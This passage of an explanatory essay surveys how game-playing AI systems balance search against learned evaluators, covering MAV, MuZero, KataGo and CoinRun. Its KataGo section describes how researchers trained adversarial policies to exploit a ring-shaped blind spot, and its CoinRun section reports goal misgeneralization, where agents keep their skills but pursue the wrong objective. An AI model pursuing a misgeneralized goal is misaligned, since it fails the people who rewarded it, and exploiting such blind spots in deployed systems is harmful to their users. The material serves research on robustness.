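Most chess programs don't have to learn a world model, because programmers write the rules of the game into them. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to predict the effects of the rules too. The model, MAV, has a language model's architecture and 2.7 billion parameters, and it learned only from text records of chess, Chess960 (chess with the back-row pieces shuffled), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, MAV writes out the new position, the legal moves and each move's chance of winning, so it serves as world model, evaluator and policy prior. On positions from chess puzzles, it predicted the next position almost perfectly.

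The researchers first added an external AlphaZero-style tree search, in which a separate program directed the simulations and MAV supplied every position and score. In chess, MAV's rating was 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move, 3131 with 500 and 3209 with 2,000. Each doubling beyond 100 simulations added about 50 points. These ratings are on a different scale from the tournament above; the transformer from Ruoss and colleagues has a rating of 2926 on it. They are also somewhat inflated, because the reference ratings come from fast games and MAV with search is too slow for such games.

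The evaluator contributed much more than search in chess, but much less in Connect Four. Schultz and colleagues measured ratings relative to a plain tree search with 100 simulations and no learned knowledge, which scored positions by playing random moves. MAV without search rated 1,317 points above this baseline in chess and 713 above it in Hex, but only 98 above it in Connect Four. Adding 500 simulations raised its rating by a further 275 points in chess, 335 in Hex and 347 in Connect Four, though part of that gain came from a slightly better way of reading the scores.

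The researchers also trained MAV to search without a separate program, by writing out a search tree as text before choosing a move. Stockfish scored the positions in the training trees. The prompt specified how many moves to consider in each position and how many steps to look ahead. The model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6 percent of the time, and it played better when it wrote larger trees. In one example, its initial scores favoured the wrong move, but it found the only winning move after extending its three best candidates by one step. Both sets of scores came from the same model, and the later scores corrected the earlier ones because the later position was easier to judge.

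### How much training replaces how much search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured most directly how much training and search can substitute for each other. It used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and rated them against one another and against a program that plays perfectly on these boards. On the 9 by 9 board, Jones then varied the number of positions searched during play from 1 to 512.

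Training a player with 10 times as much computation let it use about one-fifteenth as much during play and remain equally strong. For example, a player that needed to search 150 positions per move could then search about 10. Once the search is down to a single position, more training cannot reduce it further.

If a program considers four moves in every position, each extra step of lookahead multiplies the number of positions by four, so fifteen times as much search adds only about two steps. Training improves the policy prior as well as the evaluator. Jones's figure describes the trade-off between using computing power for training and using it for search, so it translates only loosely into the trade-off between depth and evaluator error in the bound given earlier.

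Jones had expected a given improvement in play to take much less computation during play than during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions the player may meet. This also suggests that training should fail to replace search if the goal changes, because training improves scores for the positions that arise when both sides play a particular game for a particular goal. Under a different goal those scores may be worthless, and a player that relied on them to search less would have nothing else to guide its choices.

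### Playing the same game to lose

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that closely tests this in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, although they were studying how to reuse trained networks. They trained AlphaZero-style networks for 20 hours each on Hex and on Misère Hex, which has the same board and moves, but the player who connects their sides loses. They then tested networks on games those networks had not trained for. Every program searched with 800 simulations per move, using the correct rules of the game being played.

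Hex networks often played well on a board they weren't trained on. The network trained on the 9 by 9 board won 56 percent of its games on the 11 by 11 board against the network trained there, and all of its games on the 13 by 13 board, partly because networks on larger boards completed less training in the same time. But when the goal was reversed, each of the five Hex networks lost all 300 of its games against the Misère network. The Misère network did equally badly at ordinary Hex.

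In terms of the corridor, the world model was up to date and the evaluator was not. The search could identify a lost game when it reached one, but on a board of 121 cells most simulations stop long before the end of the game and rely on the old scores. The policy prior made this worse by directing the search towards moves that help a player connect. The win rate of zero against a trained specialist shows that 800 simulations were nowhere near enough to make up for scores learned for the opposite goal, though it does not show that the Hex networks played worse than chance.

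Reversing the sign of the scores would help only in positions where the game is about to end, because earlier scores also contain assumptions about how both players will continue. In a version of chess where the player who gets checkmated wins, a program with reversed scores would give away its pieces as fast as possible. Its opponent, who also wants to be checkmated, would avoid giving checkmate, and the program would have no pieces left to force it. A player generally needs plenty of material to lose on purpose against an unwilling opponent, so the reversed scores would be wrong to treat having more material as a disadvantage.

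Much of what the networks had learned was still useful after retraining. When Soemers and colleagues trained the 11 by 11 Hex network for another 20 hours on Misère Hex, it won 98 percent of its games against a network trained for 20 hours on Misère Hex alone. The retrained network had twice as much training in total, but half of it was for the opposite goal. It had probably learned to recognise connections, which matter whether a player is trying to make or avoid them. Reuse did not always help, since the network from the 19 by 19 board won only 3 percent of its games after the same retraining.

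When the goal changes less drastically, the result is less clear. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's best moves and tested it on Horde. In this variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The transformer made legal moves 96 percent of the time. As Black, it won 76 of 250 games against weakened versions of a search program that supports the variant, though it finished last in the tournament. Its Lichess rating was 1550 in ordinary chess and 1178 in Horde.

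The transformer could have won as Black without adapting to the new objective, because capturing pawns is usually good in ordinary chess too. Misère Hex is a better test of adaptation because the outcome that wins under the old goal loses under the new one.

Mészáros and colleagues also tested the transformer on Chess960, which changes the starting position but keeps the goal. Its Lichess rating hardly changed, at 1571, but it dropped from third to fifth place in tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish. They suggest that human opponents also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches as before. The smallest transformer from Ruoss and colleagues, which faced mainly programs, fell from 2054 to 1539. A stable rating may therefore hide a loss of skill if the opponents lose skill as well.

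### What each design would have to relearn

The designs differ in how cleanly they separate the goal from the rest of the program. If the winning condition changes but the legal moves stay the same, each design can keep some parts and needs others replaced.

| Design | Parts that still work | Parts to replace or retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue and Stockfish | Search method, rules for moving | Winning condition, evaluator |
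| AlphaZero and Leela | Search method, rules for moving | Winning condition, evaluator, policy prior |
| Transformer without search | List of legal moves | All of its scores |
| MAV with tree search | Search method, predictions of moves and positions | Predictions of who has won, evaluator, policy prior |

Even small changes to the rules can require new scores. Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine altered versions of chess, including one in which stalemate, normally a draw, counts as a win. They found that the values of the pieces differed between versions. They did not test how well the original network would have played under the new rules, so we can't tell from their results how much worse an outdated evaluator would do.

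The separation between search and evaluator is visible in the files of a conventional search program. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play the chess variant Horde, because its code is written for games in which both sides try to give checkmate. Fairy-Stockfish, which is derived from it, reads a variant's rules from a configuration file and can use the same search for many games. But grandmaster Matthew Sadler's instructions for running it on Torpedo chess, in which pawns can advance two squares from anywhere, use one setting to change the rules and another to load a separate evaluation network.

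The transformer without search has no such setting for its goal. It was trained on scores from a program that already searched for checkmate, so retraining it the same way for a new goal would first require a program that could search for that goal.

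## MuZero: whether search carries an agent to new situations

A common argument for building agents that plan is that simulating consequences should help them handle new situations. Much of the evidence on this comes from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its world model as well as its evaluator and policy prior. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it on three board games and 57 Atari video games without giving it the rules. It played the board games about as well as AlphaZero, which is given the rules, and set new records in Atari.

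### How MuZero plans and learns

MuZero turns what it observes, such as the last few screens of a video game, into a hidden state, a set of numbers that represents the current situation. Its world model takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. MuZero simulates a sequence of actions by applying this model repeatedly. For each hidden state, another part of the network outputs a policy prior and a value.

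MuZero's training only requires the hidden states to support correct predictions of rewards, values and good actions. The states don't have to resemble the game, and the world model can leave out anything that made no difference to those predictions in training.

To choose an action, MuZero runs a tree search much like AlphaZero's, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. At each step of a simulation, it takes the action with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average value found after that action so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The other is a bonus of roughly

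1.25 × prior × √(visits to this situation) / (1 + visits to this action)

After 50 visits to a situation, the bonus for an untried action is 2.7 if its prior probability is 30 percent, but only 0.09 if it is 1 percent. The search therefore seldom explores actions with low prior probabilities. The rest of the search works as in AlphaZero, except that the result of each action comes from the learned world model instead of the rules of the game.

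Training then runs the world model five steps along the actions MuZero actually took and corrects its predictions. It moves the predicted rewards towards the rewards received, and the policy prior towards the proportions in which the search tried each action. It moves the predicted value towards the final result in board games, and in Atari towards the next several rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. The prior and the evaluator gradually learn from the search results, which improves later searches.

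By the end of training, MuZero may need little search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it played Atari games well from the prior alone, and that extra search helped slightly, up to about 100 simulations. In Go, its play kept improving as search time increased to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training.

### What search adds in training and in play

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated the uses of search by removing them one at a time in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They scored agents on eight tasks, on a scale from 0 for an untrained network to 100 for the full MuZero. A minimal version that looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets, and acted from the prior, reached a median of 46.7. Using the full search to compute the targets raised this to 68.5. Using it instead to choose actions during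 training, and so gather better data, gave 66.7. Doing both gave 90.3, and also searching at test time brought the median to 100.

The medians hide large differences between tasks. None of the agents in this table searched at test time.

| Task | Search for training targets | Search for gathering data | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
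| Go on a 9 by 9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero (an Atari game) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |

In six of the eight tasks, an agent that had searched throughout training kept at least 87 percent of its strength when tested without search. The exceptions were Acrobot and Go. In Go, the agent's win rate against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72 percent with search to 40 percent without it.

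The search used in training did not have to be deep. Hamrick and colleagues limited it to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, kept the number of simulations the same, and measured how well the resulting prior played by itself. A depth of 2 gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Greater depth still helped in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but it hurt in Minipacman. A shallow search can be enough in training because each search uses an evaluator that earlier searches have already improved. An agent may still need to search more than two steps ahead when it acts in situations its evaluator was not trained on.

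In the seven tasks other than Go, searching at test time raised trained agents' scores by 7.4 points compared with no search. Raising the number of simulations to 625 left the agents 4.7 points below their normal performance, possibly because errors in the world model built up. When the researchers replaced the learned model with the real game, additional simulations added only about 2 points. However, these agents were tested on the same tasks they had trained on, where search had little left to correct because the prior already contained the results of many searches.

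### Search without the policy prior

Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going a step deeper. This search ignores the prior and picks the action with the best score. Performance collapsed with any amount of it, even when the real game served as the world model, leaving the evaluator as the only learned part that mattered. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations try each action once, and choosing the one with the highest-scoring result was much worse than following the prior without looking ahead.

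The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the prior and the evaluator. The evaluator was trained on situations that the agent reached, and a well-trained agent rarely makes bad moves, so the training included few of the situations that follow them. Some of the evaluator's scores for those situations will be too low, which does no harm, and others too high. An agent that picks the action with the highest score will tend to pick actions whose scores are too high. If each of four bad actions independently has a one-in-four chance of scoring above the good one, the agent will choose wrongly 68 percent of the time. Breadth-first search simulates what follows the bad moves, so scoring errors that were previously harmless begin to affect the agent's choices.

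The learned world model has a similar weakness. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the rewards that would follow. To isolate the model, the researchers replaced the evaluator with random playouts and searched with and without the prior. Without the prior, search in the learned model failed completely in two of the three tasks. So besides saving time, the prior keeps the simulation among actions whose consequences the model can predict.

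This protection becomes a drawback when circumstances change, because the prior may rate the right action as unlikely. He and colleagues found a related problem within ordinary training. In the two control tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the better strategies that the same agents learned later. Deeper search will not find a better strategy if the model does not rate it as better.

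*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) shows that search can fail even with an exact model and an exact evaluator. In its example, the agent has ten actions at each step of a chain. One leads forward, and the others lead to a place from which the agent can never reach the reward. If the agent simulates 1,000 random sequences of three actions, it has a 63 percent chance of finding one that stays on the chain. With 1,000 sequences of ten actions, the chance is one in ten million. An agent that looked one step ahead and trusted its exact scores would always choose the forward action. The earlier bound improves with depth because it assumes that the agent examines every plan, which is seldom possible at such depths.

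In experiments on simulated robots, Chang and colleagues added the same planner to two learning systems whose world models were about equally accurate. The planner made one system better at nearly all tasks and the other consistently worse. They trace the damage to how the evaluator learns. The planner chooses the actions while the agent gathers data, but the evaluator's updates assume that the agent will follow its learned policy, which does no planning. The evaluator therefore has to score actions it has hardly any data on, and it tends to overestimate them. An agent would normally correct such errors by trying the overrated actions, but *TD-M(PC)²* points out that the planner may never take the agent to the situations the policy would have reached.

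To reduce the mismatch, Chang and colleagues train several evaluators and use the lowest of their scores, which makes the agent pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. This method consistently improved on earlier systems across more than 50 tasks. Experiments in *Dream-MPC* (2026) suggest that a planner which also samples many random actions can gather data that corrects some of the evaluator's mistakes. Another way to reduce the mismatch is to train the evaluator partly on the rewards that the planner's own actions earned, as *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) does for a robot.

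### New mazes and new tasks

Hamrick and colleagues tested agents in new situations using Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman. They trained the agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes from a generator, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator and on a hand-made maze with a different kind of layout.

Search with the learned world model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. Search with the real game as the model helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But these agents still scored far below agents trained directly on the test mazes, and at 3,125 simulations their scores fell too. Their world model was perfect, so the shortfall must have come from the evaluator and the prior. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the number of training mazes explained roughly three times as much of the variation in scores as the number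 of simulations did.

In a follow-up study with a larger set of games, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 500 levels of each of 16 games and tested them on new levels, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. An agent with no world model scored 0.36. When it also learned to predict the consequences of its actions but didn't use the predictions to plan, it scored 0.45. MuZero, which does plan, scored 0.50. Learning to predict therefore accounted for most of MuZero's improvement over the agent with no world model. Training MuZero to also predict its own future hidden states raised its score to 0.64, a bigger gain than planning had brought.

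New goals were much harder for MuZero than new levels. Anand and colleagues trained it on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm. It succeeded 97.6 percent of the time on those tasks but 26.5 percent on tasks with unfamiliar rewards, still well above the 6.8 percent for the agent without a world model. The corridor agent's world model stayed up to date when the reward moved, but MuZero's predicts rewards from past experience, so it goes out of date along with the evaluator when the goal changes. Anand and colleagues also suspect that MuZero's model overrepresents whatever mattered for the training tasks.

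### A dilemma about search

Hamrick and colleagues see a dilemma in their results. Search relies on the agent's evaluator and prior, so if these don't generalize to a new setting, search will do badly there even with a good world model. If they do generalize, the agent can act on them directly, and it is unclear why it would need a model.

Good training does not always make search unnecessary. In Go and Acrobot, search still helped a great deal, even though the agents had learned their scores on the same task they were tested on. That also means these exceptions can't show whether search makes up for a poor evaluator in a new setting.

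An evaluator can also generalize partly, a case the dilemma leaves out. In the corridor with the wall, the evaluator was too crude to choose the next step but good enough to choose among squares four steps away. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an agent of roughly this kind. They trained a world model on recorded movements without rewards. The planner had no learned value function and scored plans by how far the predicted situations were from the goal in the model's internal representation. When the researchers trained six methods on a few maze layouts and tested them on new ones, this planner did best. The other five relied on learned policies and did not plan.

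The distance measure can be applied to any goal, and the researchers could make the agent avoid a place without retraining by reversing the measure's sign. The Hex networks' scores did not allow this. The planner's flexibility came with weaker performance in familiar settings. In a simple two-room layout with plenty of good data, it reached the goal 80 percent of the time, compared with 86 to 100 percent for the other methods.

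Search can also tolerate a bad evaluator better if it compares situations that are further apart. In *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024) added random noise to an evaluator's scores. A search that moved one action at a time went from solving nearly every problem to solving none at the highest noise levels. The noise had little effect on a search that moved between subgoals, which are situations several steps apart proposed by a trained network. Eight steps of progress change the true score more than one step does, so noise is less likely to hide the change. Subgoal search also did better on unfamiliar Sokoban layouts, but its performance there dropped sharply when the subgoals were twice as far apart, probably because the network proposed situations that the agent could not reach.

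### Learning to search across a whole class of problems

In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained evaluators meant to work for every problem of a given kind. In Blocksworld, for example, the agent must rearrange stacks of blocks, and problems differ in the number of blocks, the starting arrangement and the goal. The agent is given the exact rules. Its evaluator is a network whose input describes the current situation, the goal and the available actions as relations between objects, such as "block 3 is on block 2", so it can handle any number of objects.

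The program learns by solving training problems with a best-first search. This search keeps a list of all the options it has found in the tree, whereas MuZero starts every simulation from its current situation. It always extends the option with the lowest sum of steps taken and twice the estimated steps remaining. The evaluator then learns from the search results. Solutions limit how pessimistic its scores can become, and dead ends receive a fixed penalty. This trains the evaluator to score bad situations, which was training that MuZero's evaluator lacked in the breadth-first experiment.

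The researchers tested each trained evaluator in two ways. In one, the agent took the best-scoring action at every step, without search. In the other, it used the scores to guide the same kind of best-first search as in training. The table gives the share of new problems solved in some of the tests.

| Test problems | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, up to 488 blocks (29 in training) | 100% | 79% |
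| Spanner, up to 833 objects (28 in training) | 100% | 27% |
| Transport, up to 453 objects (34 in training) | 73% | 57% |
| Sokoban, boards up to 99 by 99 (11 by 11 in training) | 14% | 32% |
| Sokoban, 10 by 10 boards as in training | 68% | 100% |
| PushWorld, same level as in training | 47% | 100% |
| PushWorld, next level up | 8% | 76% |

Blocksworld and Spanner fit the dilemma well. In both, the evaluator generalized to problems many times larger than any in training, and searching at test time made performance worse. Search was still essential during training. The first four rows of the table are among ten problem types from a 2023 planning competition, and test-time search lowered the success rate in eight of the ten.

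PushWorld, a game similar to Sokoban with irregularly shaped pieces, is a counterexample. On the harder level, the evaluator generalized too poorly to solve more than 5 of the 63 problems by itself, but a search guided by its scores solved 48.

Aichmüller and colleagues give two reasons why search hurt in the large problems. The first is the number of options. The hardest problem in one competition domain offers over 46 million possible actions at the start, but the search could extend at most 10,000 options per problem (100,000 in PushWorld and in the Sokoban tests on small boards). The second is that the evaluator became better at ranking the actions within a situation than at comparing different situations. Suppose it estimates that two actions are 60 and 62 steps from the goal when the true figures are 40 and 42. An agent choosing between them still picks the right one, because both estimates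 are wrong by the same amount. But a best-first search also compares them with options elsewhere in the tree, and it may first pursue one that is 50 steps from the goal because the evaluator puts it at 55. Evaluator generality therefore depends partly on how the agent uses the scores, and search can require more of it than acting directly does.

The researchers also trained a version with AlphaZero-style tree search, which solved 31 percent of the Blocksworld problems and none in six of the ten competition domains. They caution that more simulations or a better implementation might have improved it, so this is weak evidence against that method. LAMA, an older general-purpose planner that isn't trained on any problem type, remained ahead on some problems. It solved 44 percent of the large Sokoban problems and more of the harder PushWorld level, though there it examined about 30 times as many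 situations. LAMA computes its estimates from each problem's description, including the goal, so they don't become outdated when the goal changes.

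## KataGo: a superhuman Go program with a blind spot in its evaluator

Many of the planners that did poorly in new mazes had trained on few levels or had to learn their own world model. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019, had neither limitation. Its design is close to AlphaZero's, with the exact rules built in, and by 2022 it had trained on more than 50 million games against itself. Yet its evaluator misjudges a kind of position that amateurs handle easily, and an opponent who knows this can steer the game into such positions.

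KataGo's strength depends on its visits, roughly the number of simulations it runs before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and, beyond 128 visits, better than any person.

### Training an opponent against one program

KataGo learned by playing itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained attackers that played only against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. The attackers also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict its replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to a strong opponent, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the attacker began winning.

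A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row, and the first attacker exploited this rule. It left a few stray stones in areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as though it had already won, and the attacker passed too. Under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained on, KataGo lost the territory around the stray stones. This won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, but it no longer worked when KataGo searched with 32 visits. The loss comes immediately after the pass, so KataGo can detect it with a very short lookahead.

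Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker. Once this attacker could beat the latest KataGo playing without search, they raised KataGo's visits in stages to 131,072. The training took about a million games and 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attack still works when KataGo uses very large amounts of search.

### A ring of stones

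In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an opposing group by filling every empty point next to it.

The attacker starts with a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points beside it. KataGo usually fails to respond. For most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring, it is more than 99 percent confident that it will win. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, note that an amateur can avoid this loss almost every time by first capturing the small group inside.

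In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90 percent before move 10. The attacker began its small group on move 20 and started to surround KataGo's stones on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone with a few months of experience might have found.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

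Breaking the ring by moving or recolouring a stone or two can drastically change KataGo's evaluation, even when this makes no important difference to the game. Wu suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, and that the network cannot detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points several times and score the ring as very safe. Such rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo had little opportunity to learn to evaluate them correctly.

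### How much search helped

The table shows the second attacker's results against KataGo without the restriction on passing. The attacker used 600 visits, and giving it more visits did not help.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost most of these games.

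Search did improve individual decisions. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier attacker, and identified KataGo's last chance to win in each. With 50,000 visits KataGo found a winning move in five of the ten positions, and with 500,000 in eight. But the final attacker, which trained against much more search, set its traps further in advance. In games it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 for the earlier attacker. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions that the researchers took from games it had lost with 1 million.

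### Why a billion visits can miss a trap eight moves deep

With 200 legal moves at each turn, there are more than two billion billion sequences of eight moves, so a program that runs a billion simulations can explore only a tiny fraction of them. The search uses the same network, through both the evaluator and the policy prior, to choose which sequences to follow.

To win, the attacker must fill the points beside the ring. These moves would be wasted if the ring were as safe as its score implies, so the search is unlikely to simulate them. When it does simulate one, the evaluator still scores the resulting position as a win for KataGo, and the search turns to other moves. The scores change only when a simulation comes close to the capture.

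An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. KataGo chooses which moves to simulate using a bonus of the same form as MuZero's. Suppose the search has visited a position a million times, and in that position it is the attacker's turn. The attacker's best move has a prior probability of 0.1 percent, and the evaluator scores it 0.05 below the best alternative, on a scale from 0 to 1. With MuZero's constant of 1.25, the search tries that move only about 24 times.

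If the attacker's next move is just as unlikely and scores just as badly, the search will not try it until it has visited the position where the attacker could play it 1,600 times. That would take about four billion visits to the position where the search starts. This example covers only two of the attacker's roughly four moves in an eight-move trap.

The corridor agent with outdated scores recovered once its lookahead reached the reward, because it examined every plan of that length. KataGo searches deeply only along the lines its network recommends. Tseng and colleagues observe that the attack is more likely to succeed when KataGo spends less of its search on the area around the ring.

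### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games to start from positions with rings. By May 2023, a retrained version using 1,600 visits won all 400 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against that version, and the attacker won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

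Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs, each time training new attackers against the repaired program. The first was KataGo's own extra training, which had continued for 1.4 years by May 2024. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo.

The third repair replaced the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A comment on *Go has been un-solved* had blamed this design for the blind spot. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

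| Repaired program | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The extra training did make KataGo harder to beat. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Still, the attackers that beat the two retrained versions in the table took only 9 and 26 percent as much computing power to train as those versions did.

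The transformer, which plays at about the level of top professionals, had the same blind spot. The original attacker had never trained against it but won 2.5 percent of their games at 512 visits. In a position on an 11 by 11 board that Black was winning, the transformer gave White an 80 percent chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 2 percent. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly. During training, the transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it grew stronger. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the likely cause is self-play training, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions.

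People recognise all these attacks as the same trick, but the networks do not seem to generalize from one kind of ring to another. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, points out that rings differ in size, enclosed space, the state of the group inside and many other respects. Self-play produces too few examples to cover the enormous number of combinations.

One of the new attacks, which did not use a ring, led KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating earlier board positions prevented it from taking a stone back. The attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply beyond 1,024 visits. The developer describes this fault as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why search corrects it more easily. A modest search had also been enough to defeat the passing trick.

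*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a later design, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, reduced the original attacker's average success rate from 70 to 24 percent. The paper leaves other attacks to future work, and the three earlier repairs had also resisted the original attacker well before failing against new ones. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

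### A rare fault in a very strong player

In ordinary games, KataGo behaves like an agent whose only goal is to win, and you can usually predict its moves by asking what would help it win. Those predictions would be badly wrong in games involving the rings. KataGo still searches for the move with the best estimated chance of winning in those games, but its estimates are wrong, so its mistakes don't mean that it has a different goal.

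The error bound given earlier depends on the evaluator's largest error in any situation, and in these positions KataGo's error is close to the maximum. KataGo's superhuman rating mostly reflects its play in positions that arise in normal games, so we can infer little about this error from it. Greater strength can make the problem worse. An early version of KataGo often survived a forerunner of the ring attack, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves that happened to save its stones.

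One could object that any program playing such a complex game will have weaknesses, and that KataGo pursues winning about as coherently as anyone could reasonably ask. Finding these positions took a million games of training against KataGo alone. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the fault before.

The objection is right about ordinary play, where an opponent who isn't looking for the fault will rarely encounter it. But only discovering the attack took a lot of computation. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares Pelrine's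 skill to roughly that of an international master in chess, so the attack is not easy to carry out, although amateurs can easily defend against it. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a separately trained Go program, at 100,000 visits, so KataGo is not the only program with the fault.

These positions took effort to find, which shows mainly that they rarely come up by chance. Their rarity is little protection against an opponent who looks for them, or against any process that chooses among many options by a learned score, since it will tend to choose options whose scores are too high.

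## CoinRun: skill that transfers and a goal that does not

KataGo loses to the ring attack because its estimates are faulty, not because it has a different goal. An agent can also fail by keeping its skills in a new situation but using them to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues called this failure goal misgeneralization and reported the first experiments that demonstrated it.

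### A coin that was always at the end

CoinRun is a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they haven't seen (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle or an enemy. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like.

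Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. At each step, a neural network chose an action based on the current screen, with no search and no memory of earlier screens. In every training level, the coin was next to a wall at the right-hand end. The researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

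Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often this happened. Their agent collected the coin in 59.1 percent of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5 percent, because many of the coins were on its route. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding hazards better. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

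Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Their agents missed it less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably in the test. An agent that always ran to the end would have missed at most 2 percent of the coins in training, but even this small loss made seeking the coin the better strategy.

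Other habits were harder to remove. In a maze game, the researchers always put cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go there. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. The agents still relied on location until that region was quite large, even though going straight to the corner no longer always led them to the cheese.

### Why training favoured running right

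In the original training levels, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, so the reward could not determine which one the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever is easier, for example because it depends on simpler features of the screen.

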